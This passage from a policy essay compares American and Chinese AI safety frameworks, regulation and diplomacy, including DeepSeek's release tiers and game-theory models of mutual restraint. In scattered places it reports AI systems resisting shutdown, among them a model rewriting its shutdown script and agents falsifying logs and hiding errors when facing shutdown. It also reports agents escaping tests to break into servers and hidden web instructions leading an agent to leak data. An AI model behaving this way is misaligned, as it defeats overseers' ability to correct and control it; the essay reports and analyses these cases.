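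But the American frameworks had weakened a central commitment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each promised to pause development if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Anthropic replaced its promise with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect canceled its commitment and that Meta had also retreated. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify (conditions described by the Future of Life Institute).

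The companies defend the condition by arguing that if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will build the most powerful models. But there will nearly always be a competitor that hasn't stopped, so a promise with this condition rarely requires anything.

Some companies have since done more than they promised. OpenAI wrote on November 18 that it had paused training of internal models to meet its safety standards, according to Liu (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to allow more time for safety work. Only the companies have given reasons for these delays, and a chip shortage or technical fault could also delay training. Still, a two-month delay hurts a company in a close race, so it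 is better evidence of caution than a promise in a safety framework.

Frameworks also leave most decisions to the people who want to release the model. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind updated its framework in April. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an analysis of the update, praised its higher security standard but criticized its thin section on governance and limited accountability to outsiders. xAI does not name anyone with the authority to decide what happens when a model crosses a threshold.

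### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek published its own risk policy on December 3, 2026, so the index's finding that it had none is out of date. The company compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then puts the model in one of three tiers in each area.

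| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, protective measures and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and written evidence of a sufficient margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

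DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model through its own service and whether to publish the weights. Before publishing the weights, it must test the model without the service's filters (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026).

About a week earlier, Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12 percent of cases with the provider's filters on and 40 percent with them off, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). If DeepSeek tested only its hosted service, it would miss most of the behavior that its users abroad might encounter.

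The policy's weakness is that its tiers rate a model relative to those already released. Suppose Moonshot publishes a model that can break into most hospital networks. A DeepSeek model that is slightly worse at hacking would then fall into the lowest tier, however dangerous it was. DeepSeek could reasonably reply that its model would add little risk, since criminals could already download Moonshot's. But if every developer reasoned this way, each release would make the next one easier to justify. The American promises to pause have a similar flaw, since they also let developers take more risk when competitors are less careful.

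DeepSeek also judges its own models. Its ethics committee must have at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). Some members will presumably have worked on the release they are asked to block, and the policy is too new for anyone to know whether they will block it.

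Regulators in more than one place seem to have influenced the policy. In April, Chinese ministries ordered companies to set up committees of this kind. DeepSeek's four risk areas closely match the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice. They also closely match those in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations. Companies are starting to assess the same dangers even though their governments may compete.

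### Releases that Chinese developers delayed or restricted

In August, before DeepSeek published its policy, Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 without immediately publishing the weights. It said the model rivaled Claude Mythos 5 in cyber defense. A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks (ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

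The weights were public by October 22, roughly two months later, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Such a delay gives defenders time to fix flaws, but it doesn't make the published model safer, because the screening and monitoring stay on Z.ai's servers.

In October, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China (2026), reported that Moonshot was curbing cyber offense with Kimi and that ByteDance had a new safety department. Moonshot's limit can't affect copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

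These steps came within a few months of one another and all concern the danger that grew most in 2026, so they look like the beginning of a practice. Anthropic went further by never offering its Mythos models to the general public, but it has less to lose by keeping weights secret.

### Published test results and safety research

Chinese developers still publish few safety results. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31, or 3.6 percent, and nine of those had results by the time of launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, though the companies may have tested them privately (China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026)).

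The 3.6 percent figure may make the companies look worse than they are. The review counted an average of about 95 releases per company, so it must have included many minor versions. A company that publishes a model in ten sizes and reports tests of only the largest would score 10 percent. The review also covered no American companies, so it doesn't compare the two countries. The low number of results at launch is harder to excuse. A hospital deciding whether to install a new Chinese model on its release day will usually have no safety results from the developer.

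Research is growing faster. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up nearly 60 percent from about 36 in June 2025. Concordia AI's database also supports this trend, which two single months could misrepresent. It holds more than 700 papers from April 2023 to November 2025, or about 22 a month.

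Many of the new papers concern AI agents, and some study the kind of behavior that caused the July incidents. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the carrier China Mobile gave ten leading models tasks that required malicious actions to complete. Eight misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. Agents facing shutdown falsified logs and hid their errors, and models with better reasoning did not behave better. The Shanghai AI Laboratory released a monitor that flags an agent's unsafe actions and identifies the source of the risk. A team at Tianjin University built a system that detects an agent's mistakes, helps the agent repair the damage and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat (AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026)).

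This work refutes the idea that Chinese scientists don't care about loss of control. It is weaker evidence about companies, because most of the research groups are at universities. A professor in Tianjin can publish a better monitor that no developer installs. American safety research is more closely tied to the companies that build the models, although the index's reviewers gave even Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for preparing for extreme risks.

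### What China requires

A Chinese company must register a public AI service with the internet regulator and carry out a security assessment if the service could shape public opinion or mobilize people. Under the 2025 standards, the assessment mostly covers political content. By April 2025 the registry held 3,739 tools from about 2,353 companies and was growing by 250 to 300 tools a month, according to a research paper summarized on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. At eight to ten tools a day, most reviews are probably brief unless many offices share the work.

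In April 2026 China added two sets of binding rules. The industry ministry and nine other bodies issued the first, which requires companies, universities and research institutes that work on AI to set up ethics committees. These committees must review projects before they go ahead, and certain high-risk projects also need expert review. An earlier draft called for committees only "where conditions permit," but the final version dropped that exception.

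The other set covers AI companions, chatbots that offer a continuing emotional relationship. Since July 15, companies may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use a companion service. In one of their concessions to industry, regulators dropped a plan to make a human take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. Companies must instead intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact (AI Safety in China).

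The Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that requires a person harmed by generative AI software to show that the provider was at fault, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. Developers and providers have a greater duty of care when a system acts more independently. The standard is stricter for robots.

Most Chinese work on catastrophic risk is guidance rather than law. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, describes risks and ways to reduce them. The committee behind it, TC260, turns such ideas into technical standards, many of them voluntary. In March it set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the first meeting, Zhou told the group to anticipate frontier risks and suggested that countries recognize one another's test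 results. But the committee's priorities for 2026, which included agents, safety filters, personal data and companion chatbots, were mostly closer to everyday use (AI Safety in China).

Chinese authorities can move quickly when a product worries them. OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent operate a person's computer, spread rapidly in China early in 2026. A warning about it appeared in a state database of software flaws on February 5. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data, and TC260 then drafted a guide to installing and using it safely. Soon afterward the committee identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards in a 90-page report.

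In October, China's commerce and science ministries also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would ban exports of tools that generate malicious code and restrict exports of tools that find software flaws (EconoTimes). This would keep some dangerous tools from foreign criminals but would not stop Chinese agencies from using them. The newsletter predicted in another October headline that the controls would not end the publication of open weights.

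China still has no general AI law. Three groups of legal scholars have proposed one, and two of them discuss extreme risks, including loss of control. In April, articles in state media argued that the time was not right for such a law. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI but created no new legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China.

None of these measures requires regular *red-teaming*, in which experts attack a model to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses. Developers must update their test questions every month, but they have no comparable duty to keep checking whether a model can help make a pathogen. CAICT tests for some frontier risks, but companies choose whether to register.

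### What American law requires

The most important American safety laws come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

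These laws focus on catastrophic risks, which China mostly addresses through non-binding guidance. But each developer writes its own framework. If OpenAI sets a high threshold for danger, or leaves it vague, publishing the framework reveals the problem but doesn't fix it. The index's reviewers found that American frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds.

Revenue limits also leave gaps. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was about a fifth of New York's threshold, although its models are among the most capable that anyone can download. The threshold protects small companies from paperwork they can't afford, but it also exempts companies that publish powerful models and earn little from them.

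No federal law sets binding safety standards for frontier models. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4 (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026), but President Trump would have to sign any bill. In September he called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026).

The federal government can still stop a release. In June, the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, citing national security, and it later also restricted OpenAI's Sol model (Future of Life Institute). A sudden export order can stop a dangerous model, but it gives later developers no guidance on what to test. China's registry is at least a standing procedure that companies can prepare for.

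The table compares the main requirements.

| Requirement | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| General national AI law | None | None |
| Registration before launch | Yes, for services that could shape opinion | No |
| Published safety framework | No | California now, New York from January 2027 |
| Internal ethics committee | Yes | No |
| Outside review | Experts review some high-risk projects | Illinois audits from 2028 |
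| Regular red-teaming | No | No |

### Enforcement

Beijing has the stronger enforcement power, since a company that can't register can't legally offer its chatbot to the public. But outsiders see little of how officials use it. The authorities publish lists of approved services and often give rejected companies hardly any explanation (MEXC). Researchers can't tell from those lists whether a model was rejected for explaining how to make explosives or for criticizing Xi Jinping.

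Remler's search for biological testing suggests that Chinese rules on dangerous capabilities may go largely unenforced. The ethics committees will face the same problem, because a ministry can easily check that a committee exists but would need people with the right expertise to tell whether it ever stops a project. State bodies are still writing the standards for how reviews should work.

American enforcement is easier to observe but untested on catastrophic risk. Once a company has published its framework, employees and reporters can compare its conduct with its promises. Families can also sue over harm to their relatives. The penalties are modest. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Reporting deadlines also help only with incidents that someone notices, so a 72-hour rule wouldn't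 have helped Anthropic find its Opus 4.6 incident sooner.

The laws have at least changed what companies write. The institute noticed that American companies were expanding their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. DeepSeek set up its ethics committee within eight months of China's order. Both changes suggest that developers respond to specific government demands, though neither proves that the models became safer.

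### Whether China ignores safety or regulates it better

The claim that China ignores AI safety is false. The state has binding rules on AI services, its standards committee has a working group on safety, and Chinese scientists publish dozens of AI safety papers a month. By the end of 2026, Chinese developers had begun to delay releases and write conditions for future ones. The claim was closer to the truth for companies in 2024, when the leading ones published little safety research, and it is still partly true of the test results they publish.

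A better criticism is that China puts other dangers first. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the party's political goals constrain what companies and scientists can do. AI Safety in China reported that a large state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That judgment came before the July 2026 incidents, and by September China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control and biological risks. When Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark in July, their stated concerns included data leaks and false answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). These are real problems, but fixing them wouldn't stop an agent from breaking into another company's servers.

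The opposite claim, that China regulates AI better, is true for some people. A 13-year-old in Chengdu has national legal protection from companion chatbots, and a Chinese company must register with a regulator before launching one. The United States has no national equivalent of that registration system. But Chinese registration also enforces censorship, which leaves a user who wants an honest answer about Tiananmen worse off. California's law is more useful than anything in China's registry to someone who wants to know whether a developer tested its model for help with biological weapons.

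Neither claim has much bearing on foreigners who use Chinese open-weight models. China's registration rules cover services offered to the public, and open-source developers get exemptions with vague limits. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, concluded that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models or track their spread. They proposed a permanent center for this, with three levels of risk based on a model's capability and how widely it could spread (AI Safety in China). Their proposal would do more for foreign users, such as Airbnb's guests, than most of China's existing rules do. They thought current open models didn't urgently need regulation, but that a jump in capability could quickly change this.

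## How threat portrayals affect safety talks and cooperation

The day after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he said American companies needed to keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Two theories of international relations give reasons to expect a conflict between negotiating with China and warning about it, though Bessent apparently saw none.

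### Securitisation and the security dilemma

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of *securitisation* in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A politician securitises an issue by persuading people that it threatens the survival of something they value, such as their country, and that the threat justifies emergency measures outside normal politics. The theory is about how people come to treat something as a threat, so it applies whether the threat is real, exaggerated or imaginary.

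If Americans came to see Chinese AI this way, shared work on safety would look like help for an enemy. A senator who supported it would risk seeming disloyal, and officials would stop proposing it even where it benefited both countries. This may already have happened to the idea of letting Chinese institutions defend their computers with the latest American models. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, thought this might be useful. But they quoted the analyst Paul Triolo's view that it is "politically radioactive" in the United States, and wanted it kept off the agenda.

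Securitisation can also bring rivals together, depending on what they see as the threat. If both governments fear a runaway AI or a terrorist with a pathogen more than they fear each other, they have a reason to cooperate.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis described how the steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less secure. Those states respond with steps of their own, and everyone can end up worse off even if nobody wanted to attack. Jervis argued that this problem, the *security dilemma*, is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can distinguish offensive preparations from defensive ones.

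AI that finds software flaws is hard to classify as offensive or defensive, because a defender can repair the same flaw that an attacker would exploit. In April 2026 Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to help organizations protect themselves against attacks that Claude Mythos Preview had made possible. By July it included 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model (MacCarthy and Schonander). Anthropic may only have wanted to keep a dangerous tool from people who would misuse it. But a bank in Shanghai could see its foreign competitors becoming harder to attack while it remained exposed to a tool an American company controlled.

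The dilemma would exist even if neither government portrayed the other as a threat, but such portrayals intensify it by encouraging officials to assume the worst about anything ambiguous. A Chinese official who believes that Washington wants to cripple China is more likely to see Glasswing as preparation for an attack.

### When a warning ends restraint

Game theory can show when a warning would change what a government does. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to require their developers to be careful, for example by testing a new model for three extra months before using it. The invented numbers below show how well each outcome suits the country making the choice.

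| | The other country is careful | The other country is careless |
|---|---|---|
| We are careful | 4 | 0 |
| We are careless | 3 | 2 |

Each country does best if both are careful, because accidents are rare and neither falls behind. It does worst if it alone is careful, because it falls behind and can still suffer from the other's accidents. So each will be careful only if it expects the other to be, a situation called an *assurance game*.

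Let *p* be the probability, in one country's view, that the other is careful. Being careful is worth 4*p* on average, and being careless is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Being careful therefore pays when

**4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2/3.**

If American officials think there is a 75 percent chance that China is careful, being careful is worth 3 to them and being careless is worth 2.75, so they stay careful. Suppose a series of alarming reports lowers their estimate to 60 percent. Being careful is now worth 2.4 and being careless 2.6, so they become careless, even though Chinese laboratories are as careful as before. If China then becomes careless too, both countries get 2 instead of 4.

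A warning matters most when the officials who hear it have estimates close to the threshold. The same reports would not have changed the behavior of officials whose estimate fell from 95 percent to 80, because they would still be careful, or from 50 percent to 35, because they were already careless.

Chinese officials also hear warnings meant for Americans. An official who hears that Americans consider China reckless may conclude that the Americans are about to become careless themselves. That lowers the official's own estimate of *p*, so an American speech could end Chinese restraint even if no American believed the speech.

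Securitisation can also change the payoffs. If officials start to see falling behind as a threat to national survival, being careful alone might be worth −10 instead of 0. Being careful is then the better choice only if *p* is above 12/13, or about 92 percent, and few governments are that sure of a rival.

### Prisoner's dilemmas and repeated games

If being the only careless country is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a *prisoner's dilemma*. Being careless is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is more than 4*p* for every *p*. Both countries are careless whatever they believe about each other, and both get 2. Neither threat portrayals nor friendly speeches can change what the countries do in this game.

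This conclusion assumes that the countries play only once. If they play repeatedly and can see what the other did, each can promise to stay careful until the other is careless, and then to be careless forever. A country that breaks this arrangement gains 1 point in that round and loses 2 points in every later round. It does at least as well by staying careful if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. The race narrative undermines this arrangement, because a government that expects one winner to dominate forever has little reason to care about later rounds.

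The game that fits AI depends partly on the precaution. Some precautions help whatever the rival does. OpenAI would have benefited from watching its agents more closely before the Hugging Face break-in even if Alibaba never watched its own. For precautions like this, being careful alone might be worth 3 points, so being careful is always better by 1 point. Hostile speeches then can't remove the reason to be careful, because it doesn't depend on beliefs about China.

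Slowing development is harder to classify because a country that slows down loses time. In an interview after the May 2026 Beijing summit, quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Trump said it was hard to put on guardrails "when we are competing with each other." He sounds like someone in a prisoner's dilemma who values the lead more than mutual restraint, though he also said he wanted some guardrails. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, support a pause only if their competitors verifiably stop too. Their position fits both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma in which inspections prevent cheating, so we can't tell from it which game they think they are in.

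The main disagreement is over what happens to a careless country that takes the lead. If a rushed AI would probably escape its developers, the lone careless country should get a payoff of 3 or less, since it would be among the victims. If developers will keep control and the leader will gain a lasting military advantage, the payoff should be 5 or more. The incidents of July 2026 support the lower payoff to some extent, because the leading developers lost control of agents during tests. But those agents did limited damage, and a government could accept such accidents in exchange for better weapons. Loss of control therefore looks more like an assurance game, while military AI looks more like a prisoner's dilemma.

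### From Geneva to Shenzhen

If threat portrayals reliably prevented talks, talks should have stalled in 2026, when each government was accusing the other. Instead, they advanced.

| Date | Step in the talks | Around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First government talks devoted to AI, in Geneva | China objected to American chip controls |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Trump had just won the US election |
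| 2025 | No official AI dialogue | Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue | Officials were alarmed by Claude Mythos Preview |
| September 2026 | Agreement on a regular dialogue and an incident channel | US agencies accused six Chinese developers of covert distillation |
| November 2026 | Understanding on military AI in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Washington tightened its chip controls |

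AI first became a summit-level topic when Biden met Xi in 2023, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Talks in Geneva followed on May 14, 2024. They produced no joint statement, project or rules, though both sides described them as constructive. American officials complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials complained about the chip controls (Geopolitechs).

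The two delegations were also poorly matched. The United States sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the discussion drifting into politics and trade. Geopolitechs notes that a Foreign Ministry department that handles relations with North America led the Chinese side, and suggests that Beijing saw the talks as part of a wider effort to stabilize the relationship. The statement on nuclear weapons came six months later, at a summit in Lima.

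Official AI talks did not resume for more than two years, which Xiao called remarkable given how quickly the technology was developing. The gap began under Biden, who remained in office for eight months after the first round in Geneva, so the Trump administration's language can't have caused all of it, but Trump's team did prolong it. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes a person who urged the team during the transition to continue the dialogue and recalled that they "didn't seem particularly interested."

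That changed after Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, that Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Officials in both countries were alarmed and discussed reviving an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The two presidents agreed there to start a dialogue between their governments, and China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the agreement on May 19. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covered Boeing aircraft, beef and soybeans but didn't mention AI. But Bessent said in an interview that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models from terrorists and other non-state actors.

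Planning for the AI talks continued despite the July accusations against Moonshot and the threat of sanctions. Washington was also considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Beijing was discussing limits on foreign access to its best ones (Quartz (2026)). Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described them as the first official talks devoted exclusively to AI in Trump's second term. Less than two weeks before the meeting, Bessent, who led the American side, said that China would never pause AI development. The teams met in September alongside trade negotiations and had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges," according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

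At the end of Xi's state visit that month, the governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these seventh of eight outcomes. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," using Trump's preferred term, while Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). By China's account, Xi told Trump that the two countries could together prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times).

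Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear what kinds of incidents would justify using the channel. Almost two months later, public statements still didn't say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Both governments had promised another exchange in November. Bessent said on November 10 that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, which he hoped would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." AsiaOne's report on the meeting mentions the military understanding but no separate session of the AI dialogue. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

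The understanding on military AI is vague. Bessent said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions," but didn't say what counts as major. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the rule would work.

### What else could explain the timing and the thin results

A sudden advance in AI best explains why talks resumed in 2026. American companies had released many capable models in 2025 without talks following, but Mythos was different because it found serious flaws in software that both countries use. MacCarthy and Schonander also call the announcement of Mythos the turning point.

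Meetings between the two presidents also helped, and every agreement since Geneva came at one. Leaders want something to announce at such meetings, and a dialogue commits them to little. Both countries also wanted to keep their trade truce, and combining AI with trade talks meant the same officials were already meeting. The September summit extended the truce by two months but produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

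In May, Bessent said that China was willing to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). A country that is behind does have more to gain from slowing the leader. But the United States was also ahead throughout the two-year gap in talks, so its lead can't explain why they resumed when they did.

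The talks have achieved little partly because of how the two governments are organized. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that agreements between leaders need agencies that can test models, decide what counts as dangerous and coordinate economic and security policy. Without such agencies, a summit "produces a channel rather than a process." The problem is worse in Washington, where many senior officials leave when the presidency changes hands. The Asia Society still considers distrust and competition fundamental obstacles.

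Threat portrayals may have affected the content of the talks even though they didn't prevent them. Securitisation theory predicts that officials will keep the parts of an agreement that require little of their country and drop those that look like concessions. The results fit this prediction, since neither country has agreed to limit anything it would otherwise have built. But a prisoner's dilemma or a lack of competent staff would produce the same outcome without any hostile language. Public statements and meeting dates aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Records of what officials proposed and why others rejected it would help, but both governments are likely to keep them secret for years.

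Hostile language and talks increased together, but more powerful AI could have caused both increases, because it gave officials more to warn about and more to discuss. The pattern therefore doesn't show that hostile language helps talks.

Experiments can better isolate the effect of language. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave groups of American adults different messages about AI competition with China, including a nationalist message and a warning about the risks of an arms race. They reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) that the messages did little to change support for military AI spending or for cooperation with China. This is some evidence against a large effect, but reading one short message is very different from hearing warnings for years, and the participants weren't the officials who decide whether to negotiate.

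### Talks outside government

Scientists and former officials kept talking when governments stopped. In *Track 2* dialogues, experts from outside government discuss problems that officials may find too sensitive. In Track 1.5 dialogues, officials also attend in a private capacity. The best-known Track 2 effort on AI, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. At one meeting, participants issued a statement calling for coordinated global action on AI risks. At a later one in Beijing, they proposed red lines, including a ban on AI that copies itself without permission or deceives regulators (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*).

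Participants in these meetings can develop ideas that governments later adopt, and they can learn whether the other side's worries are sincere. A Chinese scientist who explains in conversation why self-copying agents are frightening may be more convincing than a ministry's press release. But participants can't commit their governments to anything, and people who agree to attend are probably more cooperative than the officials who would have to carry out an agreement.

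Ordinary research ties are also strong. American and Chinese scientists collaborate with each other more than scientists from any other two countries do. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and remained so in the following years, although most American papers have no foreign co-author (Bucknall and colleagues). Companies have sometimes made commitments that their governments didn't. Zhipu signed the companies' safety pledges at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, although China didn't join the governments' statement there.

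Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground in 44 Chinese and American policy and company documents, mostly from 2023 and 2024. They sorted passages by risk and judged how closely the two countries agreed. They found strong or moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. For example, both countries' documents called for users to know more about AI systems and raised concerns about unreliable ones. The judgments depended on the researchers' interpretation, and they used about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones. The American documents also relied heavily on a Biden executive order that Trump later rescinded. The study therefore identifies topics both countries have taken seriously, but not what the Trump administration would agree to.

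### What rivals can safely discuss

Cooperation on safety can itself be dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues, two of them researchers at the American think tank RAND, describe four risks. Cooperation could make dangerous AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Safety and capability are often hard to separate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. This helps prevent harmful answers, but it also makes the model more useful. If Anthropic taught DeepSeek a better version of the method, DeepSeek's chatbot might become both safer and a stronger competitor to Claude.

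Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of research and found two that may be especially suitable for cooperation: ways to verify what AI developers are doing, and shared protocols. The table shows how their concerns apply to these areas and some others.

| Topic | How both countries could benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Each can check the other's promises | Inspectors may learn unrelated secrets |
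| Shared protocols for tests and reports | Results become easier to compare | Small if each country tests its own models |
| Incident alerts | Neither mistakes an accident for an attack | An attacker could send a false alert |
| Tests for help with biological weapons | Both make it harder for terrorists to get help | The questions could reveal dangerous knowledge |
| Training models to follow instructions | Fewer accidents | A rival's models become more useful |

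Incident alerts deserve particular attention after the July break-ins. Suppose an American company's agent escapes during a test and breaks into a power company in Guangzhou. Chinese investigators trace the attack to American servers and suspect the US military. American officials could quickly call to explain what happened and how to stop the agent. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University warns that officials who already distrust each other could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation. Threat portrayals could do serious harm here, because Chinese officials who expect an American attack would be less likely to believe the call.

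The US government also can't report incidents it doesn't know about. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until four days after Hugging Face had announced it. An incident channel would therefore work much better if developers had to monitor their agents and report escapes quickly to their own government.

People who favor talks disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI and modest ones on America's. Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines for cyber operations, biological risks and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think both plans are too ambitious for now. They want experts to share information about risks and tests, and each government to decide separately what to do. In their view, the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons worked this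 way, because each country already wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons.

Hostile language would do less harm to the modest plan, since neither government would have to trust the other before acting. The plan suits precautions that are worth taking whatever the rival does, such as monitoring AI agents. But it can't produce restraint that a country would accept only if its rival did the same. If the greatest danger comes from developers rushing to beat each other, exchanging test methods will help only a little, and governments will eventually need reciprocal commitments.

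### Lessons from the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated while threatening each other with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, American officials shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons themselves worked (Bucknall and colleagues). A program that shuts down an AI agent that leaves its test environment might be a good equivalent, as long as sharing it revealed nothing about how the agent was trained.

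Scientists also helped make arms control possible. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. They showed that each side could check the size of the other's tests, which helped the two governments make progress on limiting them. American and Chinese testers could similarly measure the same AI model separately and find out the reasons for any differences in their results.

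Hostile language didn't rule out agreements during the Cold War. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983. Four years later, he signed a treaty with it that eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. The example shows that a government can call another evil and still make a deal with it, especially if it can check that the other side complies. It doesn't show that the insult was harmless, because by 1987 the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

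These precedents fit AI only in part. Missiles are large and fairly easy to count, while a model's weights can be copied onto a few drives. Private companies build the leading AI models, and an inspector may need to see those companies' most valuable secrets.

### False reassurance and verification

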